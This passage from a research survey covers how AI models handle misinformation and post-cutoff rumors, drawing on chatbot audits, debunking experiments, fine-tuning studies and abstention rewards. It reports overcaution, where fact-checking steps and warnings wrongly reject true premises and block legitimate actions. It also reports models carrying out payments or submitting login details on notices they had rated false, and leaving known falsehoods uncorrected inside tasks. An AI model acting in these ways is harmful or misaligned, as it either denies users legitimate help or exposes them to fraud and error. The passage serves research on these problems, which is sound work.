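People can also spread false stories under the name of a respected publication. Abu-Fadel describes a case in which Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the French magazine Le Point. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. The assistant could have caught this by looking for the story on Le Point's own website.

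Finding no report of an event can also be evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a search would be to find one if the event had happened. If American forces had captured a president, news sites would almost certainly have reported it within hours. Suppose a search would then have a 95% chance of finding a report. Finding nothing would lower the probability of the capture from 50% to about 5%. If a small local bridge had closed, the chance of finding a report might be only 10%, so finding nothing would lower the probability of the closure from 50% to only 47%.

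A lack of reports is evidence against a claim only if the search is recent enough to have found them. Perplexity's answer about Maduro cited a lack of "credible reporting" but described the situation as of late 2025, before anyone could have reported the raid.

Breaking news often mixes true and false claims about the same event. After U.S. forces captured Nicolás Maduro, photographs spread that seemed to show him under armed guard at an airfield. The European Broadcasting Union's fact-check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that some of them were made with Google's AI tools, but confirmed the capture itself. An assistant that found this fact-check when asked about the capture and reported only "fake" would wrongly deny that it happened. It needs to judge the photographs and the event separately.

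### Chatbots compared with search engines

Abu-Fadel describes a test, published in August 2026, in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, though Russia had shelled it. NPR put each question to six chatbots and four search engines.

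| | Results | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| First pages of search results | 120 | 18 (15%) |

A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the narrative, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page gave only false information. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time, and all six caught the false premise about the monastery.

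Some of the search engines also showed AI summaries above their links, 62 in all. Most debunked the narratives, but they failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. DuckDuckGo's were in between. The poor overall result therefore reflects problems with particular products more than with AI summaries in general.

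Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context and links. The two failure rates also measure different things, because a page of links can pass if one link is accurate, even if the user never opens it. This favors the search engines, so the chatbots' lead is probably real, but 30 questions is a small sample. One hard question could account for half of the chatbots' failures if all six got it wrong. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on other claims and found that they repeated falsehoods more than 28% of the time.

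Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that he often starts with a chatbot when a subject is unfamiliar, partly because it can find debunkings in other languages. This helps users who can't read those languages more than a page of links would.

All 30 questions had a false premise, so the test couldn't detect false denials such as those about Maduro's capture.

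A correct answer can also have poor support. Abu-Fadel cites a Washington University in St. Louis study of Google's AI summaries, which found that the cited pages didn't support about 11% of the summaries' factual claims.

### Answering before the facts are in

For the first few days after a shocking event, even a perfect search may not settle what happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model can still help at that stage. One experiment ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot and injured Donald Trump in July 2024, and another ran 6 to 8 days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main results cover American adults who suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

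Each participant described their theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Half then discussed it with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to talk them out of it. A quarter read a list of the known facts, and the rest debated the model on whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone then rated their theory again. The table shows how much more belief fell after the debunking conversation than in each comparison group.

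| Compared with | Trump shooting | Kirk assassination |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about cats and dogs | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| List of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

Reading the facts lowered belief by only about one point more than talking about pets. The conversation probably did better because it addressed each person's own reasons, though the experiments didn't test this directly. More people quit in the debunking group than in the other groups, and the researchers counted their beliefs as unchanged. Under worst-case assumptions about those people, the conversation's advantage over the fact list in the Trump experiment was no longer certain.

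The model argued differently when it had fewer facts. When it discussed the shooting of Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The share of its sentences that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about old conspiracy theories, and the share that emphasized what was still unknown was 7.2 points higher. It also asked more questions and recommended reliable sources more often. After the Kirk assassination, when investigators had released more information, its approach was much closer to the one it used for old theories.

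Trust in the official explanation rose by about five points after conversations about Kirk, relative to the chat about pets. It didn't change significantly after conversations about Trump, when there was hardly any official explanation.

The evidence that the effects lasted was mixed. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed the first one with the model were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no significant effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting.

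These results are about persuasion, and the model had instructions to argue for one side. The experiments didn't include a theory that turned out to be true, so they can't show whether the conversations improved discernment or just made people doubt conspiracies. An assistant that argued this way against a real cover-up would be denying something true.

The fact sheet the researchers put in the model's prompt is the part of their method that carries over best to ordinary assistants. The Trump and Kirk experiments both concerned events after the models' cutoffs. In the Trump experiment, the sheet was the model's only source about the shooting, while in the Kirk experiment the model could also search the web to verify facts. Costello and colleagues describe three kinds of entry: confirmed facts, claims that someone has investigated and debunked, and open questions. They recommend drawing the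 facts from several major outlets, recording the date, and listing a claim as debunked only if someone has published a debunking. The printed Kirk sheet has confirmed facts and open questions but no list of debunked claims.

A sheet for the Hartley's rumor might look like this:

| Status at 9 a.m. on March 5 | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Hartley's has announced no recall of baby formula | Company statement, March 4 |
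| Debunked | A photo of empty shelves shows the recall (it dates from a shortage in 2022) | Fact-check, March 4 |
| Open | Why two stores removed formula from their shelves on March 2 | None yet |

Without the open entries, a model may invent a reason for the removal, or treat the removal as part of the debunked story and deny that it happened.

An assistant working from this sheet could answer, "As of 9 a.m. on March 5, Hartley's has announced no recall. Two stores did remove formula on March 2, and I haven't found out why. The official recall list will show any change." The first sentence gives the user the most important information and when it was true. The answer must use the date of the evidence, because today's date would make an old finding look current. The operator also needs to set a time for checking the sheet again.

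Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use them. In 34 cases in the Kirk experiment, the model told participants that nobody had murdered Kirk, although its instructions described the killing in detail. About half of the 1,982 participants were assigned to the debunking conversation, so this happened in roughly 3% of those conversations. An assistant could catch some of these errors by comparing its draft with the sheet before replying, then rewrite any sentence that contradicts a confirmed entry.

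## Teaching skepticism that carries over to unseen claims

In a rumor's first hours, a search may find no facts to put in a fact sheet, leaving the assistant with only its general knowledge and the wording of the claim. Several research groups have tried to make models better at judging claims in this situation. Most of this work assumes that the same persuasive techniques recur across false claims, even when the facts differ.

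*Beyond Belief* offers some evidence that the form of claims changes less from year to year than their wording. It compared 5,090 English-language claims that fact-checkers covered in 2024 with 4,298 from 2023. Within each topic, only 1% to 5% of the 2024 claims shared even a moderate amount of wording with a claim from the year before, though this comparison would miss a claim that returned in different words. The paper also defined ten common forms, such as a quotation attributed to someone or a video that supposedly shows an event. Seven of them made up roughly the same share of claims in both years, but the ten forms together covered only 28% of the 2024 claims.

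### How much wording can show

True reports also quote experts and frighten people. A real recall of baby formula would be alarming, and the announcement would cite an official agency. How much a feature of the wording says about a claim depends on its likelihood ratio,

share of false claims with the feature / share of true claims with the feature.

Suppose 10% of the claims an assistant meets are false. If 65% of false claims and 60% of true ones cite an authority, the ratio is about 1.1, and such a citation raises the chance that a claim is false from 10% to only 11%. If 5.5% of false claims and 0.5% of true ones hint at a secret plot, the ratio is 11 and the chance rises to 55%. Almost half the claims with this stronger signal would still be true, and most false claims would lack it.

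The main objection to teaching models how misinformation persuades is that a model taught to distrust emotional or authoritative language may doubt true claims as readily as false ones. It would also accept a plainly worded falsehood, such as "Hartley's has recalled its baby formula."

### A playbook of persuasion strategies

Guo and colleagues tried to measure which strategies appear in misinformation instead of picking a few by hand. They took 214,646 claims that 236 organizations had fact-checked in 51 languages between January 2019 and April 2024. GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics for each claim, producing about 28,000 different labels. Two researchers merged these into 48 strategies and sorted most of them into 13 groups.

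Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. About a third of the claims manipulated real information, and 12% made information up. Only 5.5% involved conspiracy theories, but these appeared with fabrication and appeals to fear more often than expected by chance. This pattern held in all 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims, which supports the idea that some methods of persuasion recur widely.

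The earlier calculation used these figures of 65% and 5.5%, but its shares for true claims were invented because the playbook doesn't supply them. Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims true. The playbook therefore describes the features of misinformation without showing which of them are less common in ordinary news.

### Briefing a model with the playbook

The team then tested whether a model could use the playbook. GPT-4o wrote 240 false claims about eight topics in the news after October 2023, the training cutoff of GPT-4o-mini. The researchers added 40 true claims on the same topics from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o-mini rated each claim's believability on a scale from 1 to 7 while role-playing 50 American adults, whose profiles came from real survey answers.

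Each simulated person rated every claim under five conditions:

- No briefing.
- An accuracy prompt, which asked the model to consider whether the claim was accurate to the best of its knowledge.
- A reminder that a persuasion strategy shows how someone communicates a claim, not whether it is true. It also told the model to save its skepticism for claims that both used such strategies and were implausible.
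- The strategies, with how common each group was and which ones tended to appear together. The model had to name the strategies in a claim before rating it.
- The full briefing, which combined the strategies with the reminder.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its training data ran to January 2025, so they scored it only on false claims for which it reported having no factual basis.

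| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini, discernment | GPT-4o-mini, AUC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, discernment | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Strategies only | 1.61 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Full briefing | 2.06 | 0.81 | 1.96 | 0.81 |

The accuracy prompt didn't help GPT-4o-mini and helped Gemini only a little. This is unsurprising, because the prompt tells a model to use what it knows without adding any information. With the full briefing, GPT-4o-mini's discernment rose from 0.77 to 2.06. The model didn't simply become more doubtful of every claim, since its ratings of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 while its ratings of false ones fell from 3.25 to 2.63.

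The briefing affected the two models differently. The reminder spread GPT-4o-mini's ratings further apart but didn't change how well it ranked the claims. Compared with no briefing, the strategies alone halved Gemini's discernment, while the reminder alone improved it. Gemini may have treated common strategies, such as citing an authority, as signs of falsehood because the briefing didn't say how often true claims use them. A developer who tested the strategies only on GPT-4o-mini would have missed the drop in Gemini's discernment.

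The way the researchers made the claims probably favors the briefing. GPT-4o wrote the false claims under five sets of instructions, four of which described the kinds of persuasion strategies the briefing taught. The true claims were plain statements, such as the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum meeting. A model that had just read about persuasion strategies could therefore separate the two groups partly by style. Style may be a weaker clue outside the test, because real rumors can be plainer than these false claims and real news can be more emotional than the true ones. The 50 simulated people were also one model with different prompts, so their agreement is weak evidence that the results would hold for other events.

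### Briefing people, and briefing an attacker

In the trial with 749 American adults described earlier, the full briefing raised average discernment by only 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The AUC difference was significant only if the researchers excluded three entries that had come through a leaked survey link.

The briefing raised discernment by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims whose topics people said they hardly knew, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the researchers found no sign of blanket doubt. However, people rated their familiarity after reading the briefing. Also, 15% of those assigned to read about the strategies dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so those who stayed may have been more patient. AI again wrote all the false claims, so it is unknown whether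 the briefing helps with rumors that people write.

The playbook could also help someone write more convincing falsehoods. When Guo and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o, simulated readers rated the model's false claims 2.94 on average, up from 2.68 for claims it wrote without the playbook. Giving the readers the full briefing lowered the ratings by more than the playbook had raised them. The test included no true claims, so it can't show whether the readers had become more discerning or only more suspicious.

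### Doubting a notice and acting on it anyway

Better ratings are useful only if they change what an assistant does. This matters more as assistants gain tools to send payments or fill in forms for users. *Beyond Belief* tested five models on 196 false notices from fictional organizations, each paired with a genuine notice. Of the false notices, 79 were meant to obtain payments or login details, and 117 gave false schedules, places or procedures.

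The model first rated how credible a notice was, from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to take the action the notice called for, such as submitting a form with an account number, which it could do with simulated tools. The researchers also ran the test without the rating question. In another version, they warned each model before the notice that urgent messages about deadlines, accounts and fees are often fraudulent.

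The table shows the percentage of notices on which each model acted. All columns except the first come from tests with the rating question.

| Model | False notices, no rating question | False notices, rating first | False notices it had rated 3 or lower | False notices, with forewarning | Genuine notices | Genuine notices, with forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
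| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. They carried out harmful actions 15 percentage points more often on average when they weren't asked for a rating first. A test that always asks for a rating will therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use. Developers could use this effect by having an assistant rate how trustworthy a message is before taking any action that would be hard to undo.

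Some of this behavior is ordinary obedience, since the user had asked for the action. In another test, the user only forwarded the details and told the model to handle them as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and the models acted on 27% of the notices they distrusted, down from 67%. But they also carried out fewer legitimate actions. Making a notice look more like a scam, with spelling mistakes and shouted deadlines, had much less effect on what the models did. It lowered the average credibility rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only about five percentage points.

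The type of notice also mattered. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false request for a payment or login details, but acted on 48% of the other false notices, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.70 on average. A model cannot know whether a fictional office has moved a meeting, so acting on the user's request can be reasonable. The scoring also counted an action as harmful even if the model added a warning. The results are therefore most worrying for payments and login details, where three of the five models acted on about half or more of the false notices even after rating them.

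The same gap appears when the task is only to write something. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then inside a routine task with a specified output. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the statements when they stood alone and 10.0% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus did best, falling from 98.7% to 79.7%. The task instructions discouraged comments that the user hadn't asked for, so the models were partly following instructions. But people often give such instructions just to get a clean draft, and don't mean that the assistant should leave errors in.

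In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, Chen and colleagues found signs that the task didn't hide the error. The model assigned the false words about the same low probability in both settings, but its early layers gave the false statement about 40% less attention when it was part of a task.

They then changed the model's behavior without retraining it. For matched pairs of prompts, they subtracted the hidden state that led the model to comply from the one that led it to correct the error. They averaged these differences to get a direction, d, and added it to the hidden state, h, as the model wrote:

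new h = h + αd,

where α sets the strength of the push. In cases where Qwen3.5-9B had previously corrected nothing, it now corrected 58.2% of the false statements. This helps when a model already knows that a statement is false. With a post-cutoff claim it usually doesn't, and a general push toward correcting the user could produce false denials.

### What a warning costs

The forewarning reduced harmful actions significantly in four of the five models, but it also stopped some legitimate ones. With the warning, Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 7% of the false notices, down from 29%, and on 48% of the genuine ones, down from 89%. If 100 of every 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and block 369 legitimate ones, or about 17 legitimate actions blocked for each harmful one prevented. For Gemma-2-27B, the same calculation gives about three. Whether the warning is worth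 using in either model depends on how much worse it is to pay a fraudster than to make a user ask twice.

The wording of the warning may partly explain why the model blocked legitimate actions. It included the instruction "Verify any such claim through an independent official channel before acting", but the tools could only submit forms, send payments and messages, and add calendar entries. A model that followed the instruction could not check a genuine notice, so it might reasonably have declined to act on it. An assistant that can search the web could check first and would probably block fewer legitimate actions.

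In the main experiment, neither of two longer prebunking messages worked better than the short forewarning on any model. Prebunking is a form of inoculation that shows the model an example of misleading content and explains what is wrong with it before the model sees the actual misleading content. Reminding the models of the ratings they had just given worked about as well as the forewarning on average.

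All three messages made the models' ratings more accurate, raising AUC by 0.02 to 0.20, but didn't reliably change the models' actions. Qwen3-14B still acted on at least 97% of the false notices, even though its ratings improved.

The earlier finding that three messages made LLaMA-3.1-8B more doubtful without improving its AUC comes from another part of *Beyond Belief*, which is harder to interpret. Language models wrote the supposedly misleading items. When two people checked a sample of 150, they found 114 true items, 28 that nobody could verify, eight misleading ones and none that was clearly false. The AUC therefore measured how well models separated AI-written stories from official guidance, not truth from falsehood. The shift toward doubt was real, but the test can't show whether the models got better or worse at spotting false claims.

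### Training on false notices

Prompts only partly changed how the models acted, so the researchers also trained two of them to decline 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones. They trained a control version of each model only on genuine notices. The test used 203 genuine requests and 204 real attacks, about half of them from fact-checkers' archives and half from scam text messages.

| Model | Real attacks, before training | Real attacks, control | Real attacks, trained | Genuine requests, before training | Genuine requests, trained |
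|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

With the rating question, the trained Llama model acted on about a quarter of the attacks and still carried out nearly all the genuine requests. If 100 of every 1,000 messages were false, this would prevent about 50 harmful actions and block about eight legitimate ones, a far better ratio than Gemini achieved with the forewarning. Without the rating question, Llama's gain was much smaller and varied enough across three training runs that it could be due to chance.

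In the controls, training only on genuine requests made both models more willing to carry out harmful ones. Developers who train assistants to use tools could cause the same problem.

This is fairly good evidence that skepticism can carry over to unseen material, because the training notices were AI-written and the attacks were real. But the models used the same four tools in training and testing, and the researchers didn't sort the attacks by date. Attacks of this kind are also a small part of misinformation. Only 2.1% of the false claims in the fact-check archive directly asked the reader to do something.

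The wording that the models learned for declining could also cause trouble. Every time they declined, they replied that the message "shows signs of being false or a scam". If the message is a genuine notice, this reply wrongly denies it as well as failing to help. For most post-cutoff messages, it would be more accurate for the assistant to say that it couldn't confirm the notice.

### Model immunization

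Raza and colleagues use the term "model immunization" for the training on false claims and corrections described earlier. They argue that models pick up the language patterns of misinformation, such as invented citations and questions with a false premise, from their training data, and that models can learn to reject these patterns as well as particular claims.

The false claims made up only a small share of the training text. In tests on one model, Mistral 7B, increasing that share led the model to reject more false claims but eventually reduced its general knowledge.

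| Share of false claims in training | False claims rejected | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.5% | 58.4 |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9 |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2 |

The best evidence that the skill carries over comes from a model trained only on health claims. It rejected 84.2% of other false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political ones. The last two figures are well above the 45.8% average for untrained models, although that average comes from a different mix of claims. The training seems to have taught the model something general, but it worked best on health claims.

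These results don't show how an immunized model would handle a new rumor. The 200 test claims came from the same kinds of fact-checking collections as the training claims, not from a later period. Average accuracy rose from 40.1% to 52.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, many about common misconceptions. But a model may have read about these misconceptions many times before, so it may only have become more willing to use what it already knew. Raza and colleagues call for tests on newly emerging claims but didn't run any. They also acknowledge that heavy training might make a model refuse reasonable questions about subjects like vaccines.

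### Training on false-premise questions

Training on false-premise questions has the same limitation. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) wrote 2,365 questions such as "How many eyes does the sun have?", each with an explanation of the error and a corrected question. Models learned to recognize false premises from as few as 256 examples. Mixing a few ordinary questions into the training kept the models good at answering ordinary questions too.

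Hu and colleagues concluded that the models already had the knowledge to reject these premises and that training activated it. This explains why so few examples were enough and why the method may not help with new rumors. A model can learn from its training data that the sun has no eyes, but not whether a city closed a bridge last week. Training could still teach it to notice that a question contains an assumption, which it must do before it can search for evidence or admit uncertainty. The Tulu-3 results suggest that such training can help even when a model is unsure.

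The model may wrongly learn to object whenever it can't confirm a premise, as the fact-checking methods described earlier do. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* also tested fine-tuning in the style of Hu and colleagues and found the same trade-off between handling true and false premises in almost every setting.

In the paper's tests, the fact-checking step was better at rejecting false premises than at accepting true ones. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones. When it reasoned first, it accepted 21% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, it rejected 93.7% of false premises and accepted 76.3% of true ones.

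Even with the better result, the model would wrongly reject many true premises in ordinary use. The researchers read 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found false premises in about 13. If 100 questions each had one premise and 13 of the premises were false, the model would catch about 12 of the false ones and wrongly reject about 21 of the 87 true ones, so almost two thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

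To compare whole methods, the researchers scored answers from 1 to 5 and weighted the two kinds of question by how common they are:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises.

With true premises weighted at 0.87 and false ones at 0.13, a method that loses one point on true premises has to gain 6.7 points on false ones to break even, which is impossible on a four-point range. By this measure, answering the question directly worked best. The weights are uncertain because the sample was small, and the score counts both kinds of error as equally harmful. The 13% of premises that were false also includes harmless mistakes, so it is much higher than the estimate that 1 in 500 conversations involves misinformation. For dangerous claims, a developer might reasonably accept more false denials than this score allows.

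### Rewarding an honest "I don't know"

Recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a wrong guess scores the same as abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) notes that such right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing over abstaining.

A third reward can fix this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns r. If the model's chance of being right is p, then answering earns on average

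p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Abstaining therefore has a higher expected reward than answering when r is greater than 2p − 1, or equivalently when p is below (1 + r)/2. With r = 0, the model should abstain if its chance of being right is below 50%, and with r = 0.6, if it is below 80%. *TIAR* describes a method in which users choose a risk level, t, and the reward for abstaining is 2t − 1, so the model should abstain exactly when its chance of being right is below t. A developer could set t high for questions about medicine recalls and low for questions about celebrity gossip.

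*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can considerably reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

A fixed reward can also push a model too far toward abstaining. Many training methods generate several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose three answers are wrong and receive −1 each, while a fourth abstains and receives −0.5. The average is −0.875, so training reinforces the abstention even though its reward is negative. *KARL* (2026) found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. If every answer becomes an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. To address this, *KARL* ties the reward to whether the model seems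 to know the answer.

Abstaining on a post-cutoff claim treats real and invented events alike. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models more useful responses to missing information. They took complete problems in math, logic and everyday reasoning, removed or altered a condition needed to solve them, and rewarded five kinds of response differently. The invented examples in the table show how the scheme might apply to the question "Which batches of Hartley's formula do I need to return?"

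| Response | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing information | 1.0 | Do you have a recall notice from Hartley's? |
| Give a conditional answer | 0.6 | If there is a recall, return the batches listed in the official notice. |
| Abstain | 0.3 | I can't tell which batches, if any, you need to return. |
| State an assumption and answer | −0.3 | Assuming the recall covers every batch, return them all. |
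| Invent the missing information | −1.0 | Return batches 114 to 120. |

On a separate set of 274 problems with missing information, Qwen3-8B scored 22.8 before reinforcement learning. Training that rewarded only correct final answers lowered this to 8.7, which suggests that a common way of improving reasoning can make models worse at noticing missing information. Training that rewarded "I don't know" raised the score to 48.7, and the five-part reward raised it to 51.7. The five-part reward also reduced ordinary math performance less than the "I don't know" reward did. The model scored 91.5% on a standard math test with the five-part reward and 88.0% with the "I don't know" reward, compared with 93.9% after training on correct answers alone. The five-part reward's small lead on missing information is weak evidence that it works better, because Tong and colleagues used the same five categories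 to train the model and to score it.

The problems in this study lacked information but contained no rumors, so it is unclear whether the training would help with false premises about recent events. The order of the rewards might also need to change, because a person who sets a math problem can usually supply a missing number, but a user who has only seen a post about a recall may have nothing more to tell the assistant. For a post-cutoff claim, searching for evidence should probably earn the highest reward. If the search finds nothing, a conditional answer may be more useful than asking the user for more information.

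## Measuring robustness as claims age

Few researchers have tested these training methods on rumors from after a model's cutoff, and a test built from new claims goes out of date as newer models are released. Suppose a researcher collects 200 false claims from March 2026. A model whose training data ended in January can't have read them, but a model with a June cutoff may have read many of them, along with the fact-checks. If the later model scores higher, that may show only that it remembers the answers.

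The test also gets easier for an assistant that searches the web, even if nobody changes its weights, because fact-checkers keep publishing corrections. The 200 questions measure how the assistant handles fresh rumors in March, but by September they mostly measure how well it finds those corrections.

### Checking that a claim is still new

Guo and colleagues checked for this problem before testing their briefing on GPT-4o-mini. They began with 20 events and topics that fact-checkers had covered after the model's cutoff. For each one, they asked the model what year it happened, whether the model had reliable knowledge of it and what facts it could recall. The model reported no reliable knowledge of eight of them, including the Paris Olympics and a bridge collapse in Baltimore, and rated its confidence at 1 out of 5. The researchers dropped the other 12, which were recurring topics that the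 model reported earlier knowledge of.

A second check covered 800 false claims that GPT-4o had written about the remaining eight events. GPT-4o-mini reported that it had no basis for judging 398 of them and enough general knowledge to judge 370. Most of the rest resembled conspiracy theories it had already learned. The share it reported having no basis to judge was as high as 63% for some events but only 17% for the World Economic Forum's 2024 meeting, because conspiracy stories about the forum are much older than the meeting. A claim about a new event can therefore have familiar content, so a test should report results for familiar and unfamiliar claims separately.

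Both checks have a weakness because they rely on the model's own reports, and models can misstate even their own cutoffs. GPT-4o-mini reported no reliable knowledge of Project 2025, a policy plan from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. But three of the five true statements the researchers used about the project concern 2022 or earlier, so the model's training data may well have covered it.

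The test set was already out of date for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training cutoff came after the 2024 events. Guo and colleagues therefore kept only the 105 false claims for which the model reported no basis, but they kept all 40 true claims, many of which had been in the news before the cutoff.

Without a briefing, Gemini rated the true claims 5.26 on average, compared with 4.03 for GPT-4o-mini. Their ratings of the false claims were closer, at 4.38 and 3.75. Gemini's training data may have included some of the true events, or Gemini may be better at judging claims. A model that recognizes the true claims can get a high discernment score without any skill at judging new ones, so a cutoff check should cover true claims too. A safer rule is to use only claims that first appeared after the model's release.

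### NewsGuard's recurring audit

NewsGuard keeps its test fresh by replacing the claims each time. It began auditing chatbots in July 2024, monthly at first and now quarterly. NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* describes the method. Each audit takes 10 false claims from the company's database and puts each one to every chatbot in three ways:

- An innocent prompt asks neutrally about the claim.
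- A leading prompt assumes that the claim is true.
- A malign prompt asks for help spreading it.

Each chatbot gets 30 prompts, so an audit of 10 or 11 chatbots produces 300 or 330 answers. For each prompt, the chatbot can repeat the claim, debunk it or decline to respond.

The best-known result comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they used to decline, using whatever they found.

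The audits in between don't show a steady rise. The rate was 40% in NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), higher than the 35% in the August 2025 audit. It was only 20% in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), one month before the August audit. The table adds June 2025 figures from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025). The table's last column leaves out non-responses.

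| Audit | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked the claim | Repeated, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The near-doubling depends heavily on which months are compared. Between December 2024 and July 2025, repetition appeared to halve. NewsGuard suggests that July's result was better because there were fewer fast-moving news events than in June, which had brought a war between Israel and Iran. The audit's design also changed. NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) covered seven languages.

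The drop in non-responses is steadier and easier to believe. As chatbots stopped declining to answer, they gave more false answers but also more debunks, which rose from 51% to 65% over the year. NewsGuard's broader fail rate, which also counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35% (*One-Year AI Audit Progress Report*, 2025). Which measure is better depends on how much harm a non-response does, which may be very little when a claim is only a few hours old.

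The rate was above 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), which covered 11 chatbots. The public page for the next audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), lists the same 11 chatbots but gives no rate, and readers have to fill in a form to get the full report. NewsGuard also audited Mistral's Le Chat in April 2026. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* reports that Le Chat repeated state-sponsored claims about the Iran war in half of its English answers. This result is little evidence of a general trend because it covers only one chatbot and one war.

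Like the NPR test, NewsGuard's audits use only false claims, so they can't detect false denials. The prompts also differ from ordinary use because a third of them ask for help spreading a falsehood. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this on the grounds that some real users have an agenda.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells testing to AI companies and licenses its database of false claims to them. This gives it a reason to publicize failures. The licensing could also affect the scores, since the audit's claims come from the same database and a company that licenses it could give its chatbot the answers.

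### How much 30 prompts can show

If a chatbot repeats false claims in a share p of n independent answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.35 and n = 30, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.087, or about 17 percentage points. A chatbot that scored 35% could plausibly have a true rate between 18% and 52%.

Rankings of individual chatbots are therefore shaky. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude had the lowest rate at 10% and Gemini the next lowest at 16.67%, a difference of three versus five answers out of 30. Larger differences are more informative. Euronews (2025) gives Perplexity's rate as 47%, or 14 answers, up from none a year earlier, though the claims were different.

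Even 17 points is too narrow a margin, because the 30 prompts cover only 10 claims. A chatbot that accepts a claim in one wording will probably accept it in another. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

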